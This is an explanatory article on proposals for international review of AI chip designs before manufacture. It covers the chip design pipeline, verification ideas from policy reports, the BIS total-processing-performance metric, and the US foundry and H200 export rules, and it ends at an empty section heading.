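# International review of AI chip designs before manufacture

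## What is being proposed, and at what point would a chip be reviewed?

International review of AI chip designs before manufacture is a proposal to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Any company or state that wanted to make a new AI chip would first submit the design to an international ethics or safety authority. No factory could lawfully produce the chip until the authority approved the design.

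An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is another. No treaty or law has created an international authority to review the designs of these chips before manufacture, and nobody has published a complete plan for one. The idea appears in print only in a few passages of technical reports on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, in a draft treaty that would restrict chip production, and in a looser body of writing on the ethics of hardware. These sources differ over what the authority would be for, and its purpose largely determines when it would need to see a design.

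### From architecture to finished chip

A new chip starts as an architecture, the high-level plan of its computing units, memory, connections and security functions. Architects at the design company draw it up from performance targets and earlier research. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes designers repeatedly revising the specification as they weigh cost against performance. Engineers then write the hardware description code, which specifies what the circuits do.

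Design companies seldom write all of a chip's design themselves, because they license ready-made components from outside vendors. *Fab Forensics* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha) distinguishes two kinds. "Soft" blocks come as source code or as logic that the vendor has already processed. "Hard" blocks come as finished mask layers, tailored to one factory's process, which the designer merges into its own drawing. An applicant to the authority could therefore be held responsible for circuits whose source code it had never seen.

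A synthesis program then turns the code into a netlist, which lists the circuit elements and the connections between them. A place-and-route program turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Bloom and colleagues describe the layout as essentially a large database of polygons. Along the way, engineers simulate the design, scan the code for errors and prove mathematically that parts of the logic behave as intended. For commercial reasons, design companies already do some of the checking that a reviewer would want to do.

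At tape-out, the design company hands the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. IAPS estimates, from conversations with people who know the process, that a leading AI chip takes a year or longer to reach this point. Google's deployment dates offer only a rough check, because design work on successive generations may overlap or pause. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after the first, and the third and fourth followed at intervals of 15 months.

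After receiving a design, the foundry's staff add, remove and reshape polygons to suit their machines, for example by widening lines too fine for the equipment to reproduce. Specialised machines then write the masks, the stencils through which the factory prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. Bloom and colleagues treat the masks as the point at which a design becomes committed to physical form. The wafer then goes through hundreds of depositing, patterning and etching steps, which take months.

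Finished wafers usually go to another site to be cut into individual chips, which are tested before the good ones are packaged. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's H100, packages the processor alongside separate stacks of fast memory. Server makers then build the packages into machines for data-centre operators. The layout that the foundry receives at tape-out therefore describes only part of what the customer gets, and an authority would have to decide whether "the design" means the processor alone or the whole package.

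### Where a review could sit

A review could come early, while the architecture is still a plan and is easy to change. If the authority wanted a secure processor on the chip, or a limit on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, the architects could revise their specification before anyone had written code based on it. An early review can settle whether a chip of this general kind should go ahead, but it cannot establish what the chip will contain, because there are no circuits to inspect yet and a designer could add a hidden function at any later stage.

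By tape-out, the code, the netlist and the layout all exist, and reviewers can check them against one another. But a refusal at this stage would waste a year or more of work by a large engineering staff, and a slow decision would delay a product whose successor may follow little more than a year later. Applicants would press hard for approval, and an authority that had raised no objection earlier would find a refusal awkward to defend. The layout is also not quite final, because the foundry still edits it after tape-out. The authority would have to approve the edited version or track every change between tape-out and the masks.

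The fullest published passage on the subject is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which suggests that numerous tests may be necessary throughout the design process, rather than a review at only one of these moments. This seems better for any authority that cares about both a chip's purpose and its contents, but it is also more intrusive, since reviewers would have access to a company's most valuable secrets for a year instead of examining them once.

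### Why hardware attracts regulators

Chips attract interest because everything else in AI development is difficult to regulate. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and a government has little hope of counting the copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by 19 researchers, is the best-known argument that chips and data centres make better targets for scrutiny. eeNews Europe reported on the paper in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*.

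The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the argument in five parts. First, the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing power, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, computing power is detectable, because large clusters of chips occupy buildings and use electricity. Third, governments can exclude people from it, as they can from any physical good. Fourth, governments can measure it in operations per second or numbers of chips. Fifth, few firms supply it, and TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

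All five points support controls on chips, but they support a review of *designs* less directly. A design is a file, and until the masks exist, people can copy it, steal it or send it abroad, just as they can an algorithm. A design review can be enforced through the factory, because the designer needs one to make the chip. An authority that saw only the files could not enforce its decisions, so it would also need to be able to monitor the factories.

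The review would also cover only chips that have not yet been made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. Scher and Thiergart estimate that any measure that depends on new chips needs more than a year before those chips make up a large share of the total. However, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous AI comes to need far less computing power, tracking new chips, the kind design review would cover, remains feasible, while finding hidden stocks of old ones becomes intractable.

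### The idea in print

The two passages closest to the proposal are both by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose staff have drafted several plans for halting dangerous AI development. Aaron Scher is an author of both, so they are hardly independent.

Scher and Thiergart ask how two states, such as the United States and China, could each confirm that the other was keeping an AI agreement. One option is to equip chips with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or limit its use. But a state that distrusted its rival would worry that the rival had built in a back door to defeat these mechanisms. They therefore write that international inspectors may need to evaluate the chip designs, and then confirm that a few randomly chosen finished chips match them. They imagine "a small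 contingent of experts from each country" doing this work under strict information security so that the designs do not leak.

The passage is narrower than the proposal. It applies only if an agreement relies on mechanisms inside the chip, and inspectors would check those mechanisms for sabotage, not judge whether the chip should be made. It also gives them no veto. Scher and Thiergart's report does not cover enforcement, including what happens after a failed inspection. Only one of their chip-production measures involves a licence from an international authority, and it applies to exports. Members of the agreement would share a list of countries to which nobody could sell AI chips without permission. That permission would depend on the buyer, regardless of the chip's design.

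*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closer to proposing a power to approve chip designs, but only in half a sentence. Its list of uses for on-site inspections at chip factories includes checking that a factory is "only manufacturing authorized chip designs". It does not specify who would authorise the designs or by what standard. A separate item on the list is verifying that new chips carry hardware-enabled mechanisms built to specification.

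Both documents rate how ready such measures are. The appendix to Scher and Thiergart's report rates the feasibility of evaluating chip designs and testing samples as "Medium", with a timetable of one to four years. "Medium" means that the measure needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply within a year. Physical inspection of factories is rated "High", with a timetable of less than one year. These ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic. They rate factory inspections "Medium", which on their scale means significant effort before real-world use, and the check on mechanisms "Low", their grade for things that lack even a working prototype.

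The grades cannot be compared directly because the scales differ, but watching a factory ranks as easier on both scales than establishing that a chip contains what it should. Watching a factory may still be harder than its grade suggests. The grade covers factory inspection in general, including counting wafers and interviewing staff, while a rule about authorised designs requires inspectors to know which design is on a given wafer.

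The idea has not become common since. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories. Three of the eight proposals include inspections of chip factories, and two include caps on chip production. Approval of chip designs has no category of its own, even though Scher and Thiergart's proposal is one of the eight. This is presumably because Koopmanschap and Barten merged closely related measures.

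### Three kinds of authority

These sources describe, or at least hint at, three bodies that would do quite different work.

One version is a technical body that confirms agreed safety functions. States would first settle what an AI chip must be able to do, such as report its location or refuse to run without a valid licence, and the body would check each design against that list. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would do this kind of work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also says that rival states would need multilateral auditing of hardware and software components before they could trust them to be free of secret back doors. *A new model for compute center verification*, an undated forum post, gives a simple example of a required function. New chips would need hard-wired circuits that save snapshots of the model in training for an international agency to inspect. However, the approval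 in that scheme covers use in AI training, and a factory could presumably make a chip without it. This version of the authority has the clearest test for approval, but it is useful only if the safety functions work. The board reports expert estimates of what hardware verification between states would take, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

A treaty body that limits production would be less interested in the details of a design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, covers chip production in Article VI. Its notes propose monitoring the manufacture of fast memory and processors, the packaging, testing and server assembly that follow, and the supply of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. Chip sales among member states would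 be presumed approved, but sales of chip-making equipment would not, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory built under the treaty could keep producing long after its owner had withdrawn. If monitoring proved infeasible, the proposed alternative is to ban all production of new AI chips.

Barnett and colleagues outline a similar moratorium and think it would be easier to verify than most AI rules, since rival states need only confirm that nobody is making cutting-edge chips. A total ban would leave nothing to review, but under a cap the authority would still have to decide which chips count, and a brief look at the design may be enough for that. According to the drafters' commentary, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* on the website If Anyone Builds It, current AI chips can be recognised by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication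 units, although these features will change as designs do.

The ethics board, the version that the word "ethics" in the proposal most naturally suggests, would judge whether a chip is acceptable at all. No published document sets out its members, criteria and powers. Its absence from Koopmanschap and Barten's survey is weak evidence of this, because they left out proposals that discuss institutional design or put forward a single policy. But the related literature also suggests that no such plan has been published. Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to other firms, has had an internal working group on AI ethics since about 2017 and launched a manifesto on trust in AI two years later, as its general counsel recounts in Arm's *Engineering Ethics into AI* (2019). Arm was setting principles for itself, and no outsider could refuse a design.

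The nearest academic work is *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* by Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026), who held a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 with experts from universities, industry and government. They argue that AI ethics should extend to the chip supply chain, where the harms include forced and child labour in mines, carcinogens in factories and toxic waste. Their main remedies are mandatory emissions labels, cooperation between chip-producing regions and wider access to hardware, including funding for open-source designs. A board that took up these concerns would spend most of its time on mines, factories and trade rules. Some of the damage, however, follows from design choices. The research they review links finer patterns to greater use of water and chemicals, and additional mask layers to higher carbon emissions. A reviewer could see the fineness of the patterns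 and the number of mask layers in a layout. To judge a chip by its eventual use, such as training a medical model or a weapon, a board would need some sign of that use in the design.

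## What can a chip's design reveal about the AI that will run on it?

An AI chip's design seldom reveals what AI will run on it. The matrix calculations it is built to perform work equally well for a chatbot, a weather forecast and a search for new poisons. Whether an AI system is dangerous depends mostly on the model, its training data and its users, and these seldom exist when the layout reaches the foundry. The chip will then run in a data centre for several years, often with models that nobody had thought of at the time of the review. A review board could therefore assess a design correctly and still not know whether the chip would be used to cause harm.

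This general-purpose objection concerns a chip's use. Reviewers could still learn a good deal about the chip itself.

### What reviewers can and cannot see

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because the company has published so much about it. The figures below are for the faster of the chip's two original versions. They come from Nvidia's product page and the technical description that Nvidia (2022) released when it announced the chip.

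| Property | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at each precision | 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits, 1,979 trillion at 8 bits |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes, read at 3.35 terabytes a second |
| Links to other GPUs | 900 gigabytes a second |
| Area of the processor | 814 square millimetres |
| Security functions | An isolated environment that protects code and data from the machine's owner |

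Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but coarser. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, while neural networks can work with 16 or 8, so a chip that is 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64 was plainly meant for AI. Other features can also show that a chip was meant for AI. Nvidia's H100 has circuitry that speeds up transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, by switching between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Only two of its 66 processing clusters can draw graphics, although Nvidia calls it a graphics processing unit.

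Reviewers could tell an AI chip from other chips fairly reliably. That alone is useful, because it would spare almost the whole chip industry from review. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

Even the visible properties are less definite than the table suggests. The H100's layout contains 144 computing units, but Nvidia sells one version with 132 of them active and another with 114. The layout also has connections for six stacks of memory, and the faster version uses five. Reviewers would learn a chip's maximum capability from the layout alone, but the product sold may be less capable.

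A chip's design contains no information about the model that will run on it, because the operator loads the model into memory after buying the chip and can replace it at any time. The training data and the rest of the software are also loaded later. Reviewers cannot identify the user from the design either, and that user may be one of thousands renting the chip from a cloud company. The design also doesn't show how many chips will work together, since that depends on how many the operator buys and how it connects them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models typically use more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips.

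Even once a chip is running, it can be hard to tell what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### Reducing a design to two numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes export rules for chips, summarises a chip's capacity in two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

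TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

BIS (2025) defines MacTOPS as the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each of these operations, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet can be used for 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it works at several precisions, the highest TPP counts. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of all the logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

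The speed must also be the one for dense matrices. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a matrix. Without the shortcut the speed is half as high. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip give the unrounded dense figures, which produce these results:

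- At 16 bits: 989.4 × 16 = about 15,830
- At 8 bits: 1,978.9 × 8 = about 15,831
- At 64 bits: 66.9 × 64 = about 4,282

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,830, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest US export controls begin. Dividing it by the chip's die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4. If the H100 could calculate only at 64-bit precision, which matters most to many scientists, its TPP would be below 4,800.

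A high TPP means that a developer needs fewer chips, or less time, for a given amount of training, but it doesn't show how many chips the developer will use. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One H100 working constantly at its 16-bit peak would need about 320 years. Ten thousand would need 12 days, and 100,000 would need 28 hours. Real training would take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak speed. The threat ranges from none to serious across these three cases, although the TPP is the same.

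TPP also does not measure memory speed. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 70 gigabytes if each is stored in 8 bits. To answer a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of them for each fragment of a word it produces. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can do this at most 48 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. A chip with the same TPP and half the memory speed would answer a single user about half as fast.

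An authority that cared only about TPP would hardly need to see a design. BIS takes the speed from the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its own literature. Reviewers with the hardware description code could count the multiplying circuits and work out the speed, which would expose a false claim. But they would still have to know how many units the manufacturer planned to activate. The slower H100 is made from the same silicon as the faster one, but its TPP is only about 12,100.

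### One chip, many uses

When Nvidia announced the H100, it published projections of the chip's performance on a range of tasks. The genomics example used 8 H100s, a large chatbot used 32, climate modelling used about 1,000, and the largest example of training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, used about 16,000. A model meant to help design a pathogen could be trained with the same matrix operations at the same precision as GPT-3, so a reviewer could not tell from the chip's layout which project it was for.

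Even specialised circuits can have very different uses. The H100 has instructions that speed up an algorithm for comparing DNA sequences, and Nvidia also promotes them for guiding robots around a warehouse. A biologist could use the same instructions to diagnose a disease or to study how to make one worse.

US regulators have struggled with a much easier version of this problem, separating chips for large-scale AI from chips for everything else. Part of their test is whether a company designs or markets a chip for data centres, but a chip's layout doesn't show how it will be marketed. Buyers can also ignore the marketing. O'Gara and colleagues describe customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS asked the public how to refine its criteria to cover only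 chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems. The 2025 rule still included the marketing test.

### What the design makes possible later

The best reply to the objection is that, although reviewers cannot foresee how a chip will be used, its design determines whether anyone can find out afterwards or intervene. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, was valid and up to date. It could also require an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. These functions would be available even if governments did not use them at once.

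Secure hardware takes years to develop and spread, which is a reason to look at designs early. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop hardware that is secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for it to become widespread enough. If a government waited for a crisis before asking for such hardware, it could take another five and a half to eight years to get it into wide use.

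Reviewers could also examine the counters that record a chip's activity. The H100 already counts its operations and the traffic on its links, which could in principle help inspectors check how much training a company had done. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for policing a company determined to cheat, because they were made for debugging and firmware can access them. Whether firmware can alter a counter depends on the circuits, so reviewers can establish this from the design. A designer can correct the problem cheaply before manufacture, but perhaps not at all afterwards.

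The extra circuits may not take up much room either. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to shut down part of it. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add up to less than half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks do not exist yet, and Ansari classes them as needing research and development.

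These security functions may not need to be inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the central task of verification as identifying the models, data and code that a developer used, none of which appear in a chip's design. It sets out six largely independent ways to do this, only one of which uses security features in the chip. Two others use devices attached to the chips, some of which could be fitted to chips already in service, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

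Still, Baker and colleagues think that functions inside the chip could give the fullest view of what the chip does, and they warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced. Many of the alternatives are also unbuilt or untested. The case for design review is therefore strongest if external devices work badly.

Firmware also limits the reply. Reviewers may be able to show that a chip runs only firmware signed with a particular key, but they cannot know what the key's holder will sign in five years. On balance, the reply works as a defense of review by a technical body of the kind Scher and Thiergart imagine, which would check whether a chip lets others verify its use. It is a much weaker defense of review by an ethics board that wants to judge the use itself.

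### Chips with narrower uses

The objection would be weaker if chips became more specialised, and some have. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built a chip called the HC1 with a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wired into it. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the company encodes the model's weights, or parameters, in the chip's transistors, so the design does reveal the model.

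But reviewing such a chip amounts to reviewing a model, which would be far easier to test in software. The model must also exist before the chip, so refusing the chip would come too late to prevent the model's training. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer. If the HC1 were blocked, users could still run the model, only more slowly. The HC1's users can also adjust the model's behaviour with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, so even this design does not fix everything the chip will do. AMD (2026), an American chip company, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose GPUs.

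Most chips for inference, the running of a finished model, can run any model that fits. TPP does not distinguish them from training chips. The H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, and Nvidia promotes 8-bit arithmetic for both training and inference. Inference can also pose risks. Ansari lists extra computation during inference among the ways developers can make a model more capable without crossing a training threshold.

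Limits on the links between chips are more promising, because the design would then partly show how many chips will work together, which is the most important of the missing facts. In its 2023 rule, BIS invited proposals for chips that could not train large models. In the example it gave, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data at high speed within a set, but the set could send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second. At their 16-bit peak, 256 H100s would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. Chips four times as fast would need less than four months, so the permitted size of the set would have to shrink as chips improved.

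The limit makes it slow to train one model across several sets of chips. In ordinary training, chips share their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, an update is about 20 gigabytes. Sending it out of the set would take 20 seconds, compared with less than a twentieth of a second over an H100's own links. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which are usually slower than one gigabyte a second. These models are small by current standards, but Ansari rates link limits built into chips as speculative and finds no analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without obstructing legitimate computing. A limit of 256 chips would also obstruct Nvidia's climate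 model, which needs about 1,000.

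## Does any government already control which chip designs may be made?

No government is known to require approval of an AI chip's design before a factory makes it. The closest existing rules are American export rules. Since January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required foundries to establish who designed an advanced chip, or roughly how big it is, before they deliver it. In November 2026, BIS tightened this requirement for designers in China and several other countries. Another rule, from January 2026, requires independent tests of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips before they are shipped to China.

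The rules bind factories outside the United States because those factories depend on American technology. A chip made abroad can fall under US export law if the chip, or a major part of the factory that made it, is the direct product of American technology or software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the first of the foundry rules, production of advanced chips requires such technology. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China.

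### Why the rules do not rely on design files

BIS began restricting chips above certain performance levels in October 2022. Foundries had trouble applying the limits because they depended on customers to tell them how fast a chip would be. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory in a product as a warning sign, which they had to investigate before shipping it.

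A serious failure came to light in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC inside. The chip matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nanometres and below to Chinese customers, as TRT Global reported in *США требуют от Тайваня прекратить поставку чипов Китаю*.

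By January 2025, BIS had concluded that its warning sign of 50 billion transistors was too weak. Some chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order a chip just under the threshold and pay a packaging company to build it into a more powerful product. Checking design files would also be difficult. BIS understood that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing them, and it noted that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from its design file anyway. It chose two cruder measures. One is the node, or generation of manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. The other is the number of transistors, which the foundry can confirm with the packaging company.

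This is the most direct comment by a regulator on reading chip designs, and it is discouraging for the proposal. The contracts are a smaller problem than the difficulty of judging performance, because an authority could make disclosure a condition of approval. But while a foundry normally receives only the layout, an authority could also demand the hardware description code and question the engineers who wrote it. BIS's experience is therefore a better argument against reviewing layouts alone than against design review in general.

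### The presumption of January 2025

The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any advanced logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a restricted data-centre chip. Mondaq and BIS describe three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count of the finished product.
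- An approved packaging company attests to that count.

The limit for the second and third routes was 30 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China*. BIS applies this limit to all the transistors in the package, not just those in the processor.

An approved designer is a company on a list that BIS publishes. The first version named 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. A committee of several US agencies decides which companies can join. It considers each company's export compliance record, customers, ownership and ability to prevent misuse of computing resources. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. A second list covered 24 packaging companies.

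None of these criteria concerns the chips themselves. Once Nvidia is on the list, it can design any chip without asking the committee again, although it still needs licences to sell its fastest chips in some countries. The proposal would require approval for each design rather than for the designer.

Authorised status is a stopgap for companies that are not yet on the list. A designer qualifies if it has no Chinese parent and has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the US trusts on export control. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry completes a vetting form and reports to BIS every quarter, listing each type of chip by name and designer and stating how many the foundry sold. An international authority would need to keep much the same register.

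Designers originally had to apply for the permanent list by April 2026 to keep their authorised status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant keeps the status for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, and to require fewer than 430 hours of paperwork in total, which is probably less time than a review of one chip design would take.

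### What changed in November 2026

The foundry provisions are a small part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November and is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

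For foundries, the rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the clearest account of the changes. Put together with the parts of the 2025 rule that survive, they leave a foundry with the following steps before it can transfer a chip:

1. It checks the node. If the chip is an advanced logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, the foundry presumes that it is restricted.
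2. It finds out where the designer is located and where the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Either can bring the designer under the new limits.
3. It checks whether the designer is approved or authorised. If so, the designer's own statement about the chip's performance can still overcome the presumption.
4. If the designer is neither, its location matters. Designers in most allied countries can still rely on the transistor count. Designers in China, in other countries that already faced US limits on advanced chips, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil generally cannot.
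5. If the chip still counts as restricted and the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs a licence to transfer it, whatever the destination.

The fifth step is new and affects some countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli companies cannot become authorised designers, because Israel is in neither of the two trusted groups. An Israeli start-up with an advanced AI chip has to get onto the approved list or have its foundry obtain a licence for each transfer that needs one.

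TSMC almost immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers would generally have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had until then still been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments.

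According to the same Reuters report, TSMC could previously check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs, and make the chips if they were outside the controls. Under the new rule, such a check no longer helps the affected customers. This check was the closest any of these controls came to a design review. BIS withdrew it for the customers it trusted least, so its confidence in technical checks evidently depended on who supplied the information.

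Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a source who warned that the delays could reach processors for phones and self-driving cars, since the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about ten years old and common in consumer products. The presumption about these nodes dates from January 2025, though the article presents it as new, and the change is that fewer designers can overcome it.

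The scale of the disruption is still unclear. TSMC told Reuters only that it was aware of the rule and would comply. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware gave neither the number of shipments nor the length of the delay. The rule is also interim, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies raise concerns during the comment period.

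### Laboratory tests on the H200

The foundry rules rely heavily on statements by companies. The rule for the H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, also requires a test by an outsider. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 would be under both limits.

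The Federal Register (2026) summarises the conditions the exporter must meet. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and supply there must be sufficient. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures. An independent third party must test the chip in the United States to verify its performance specifications. Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* adds that China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy, and that Chinese buyers may not use them for military purposes.

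Neither the summary nor the news report names a laboratory or describes a test method. The laboratory presumably measures the two figures that determine eligibility, arithmetic speed and memory speed. Engineers can measure both by running programs on a finished chip, without seeing its design. Such a test would expose a manufacturer that had understated a chip's speed. It would be much less likely to find a hidden circuit that stayed inactive during the test, or to show whether someone could later reactivate computing units that the manufacturer had switched off.

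One of the other conditions comes closer to controlling production. The exporter must certify that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. This condition concerns what a factory makes and for whom, but BIS imposes it to protect supply, not to ensure that the design is safe.

### How close this is to the proposal

| | Proposed design review | US foundry rules | US rule for H200-class chips |
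|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An international authority | BIS, with other US agencies | BIS |
| What they examine | The chip's design | The designer's identity and location, and the chip's performance or transistor count | The finished chip's performance, American supply and the buyer's security |
| Who does the checking | The authority's reviewers | Foundries and packaging companies; US agencies vet designers for the approved list | An independent tester in the US; the exporter certifies the rest |
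| What needs permission | Manufacture | Transfer of certain chips | Export to China |

The American rules allow a foundry to make chips for an unapproved designer, so long as it does not hand them over. But no foundry would want to make chips it could not deliver, and the reports that TSMC halted orders suggest that the rules affect production as well as shipping. An authority could probably control most contract manufacturing by restricting transfers. Such a rule would be much weaker against a company or state that designed, made and used its own chips.

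The foundry rules also show that a government can quickly make chip factories screen their customers. BIS released the November rule on the 16th, it took effect on the 19th, and by the 20th Reuters was asking TSMC about halted orders. This was possible because few companies can make advanced chips. BIS gives the same reason for collecting its quarterly reports from foundries, since there are far fewer foundries than designers.

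However, the speed came from tests that are easy to apply. A foundry can check the process node, the parent company or whether a name is on a list without judging what the chip is for. The drawback is that the presumption also covers processors for phones and cars. A design review could exempt them, but it would need expert reviewers and more time for each case.

It is unclear whether foundries can detect a designer who is determined to lie. An approved designer's word is still enough to overcome the presumption, and in the Huawei case the evidence came from a product that was already on sale. Enforcement may also be uneven. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a member of the House of Representatives was still calling for the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers.

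The American system would also be hard to turn into an international one. Much of it depends on nationality. A Chinese designer cannot join the approved list, however harmless its chip, and China would be unlikely to accept that test from an authority it had helped to create. The authority would need criteria that applied equally to American and Chinese designs. The US rules supply only a few of these, such as total processing performance (TPP), memory speed and transistor count, and they all measure how powerful a chip is. A chip with a back door could therefore score the same as one with excellent security functions.

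## What would make a design pass or fail?

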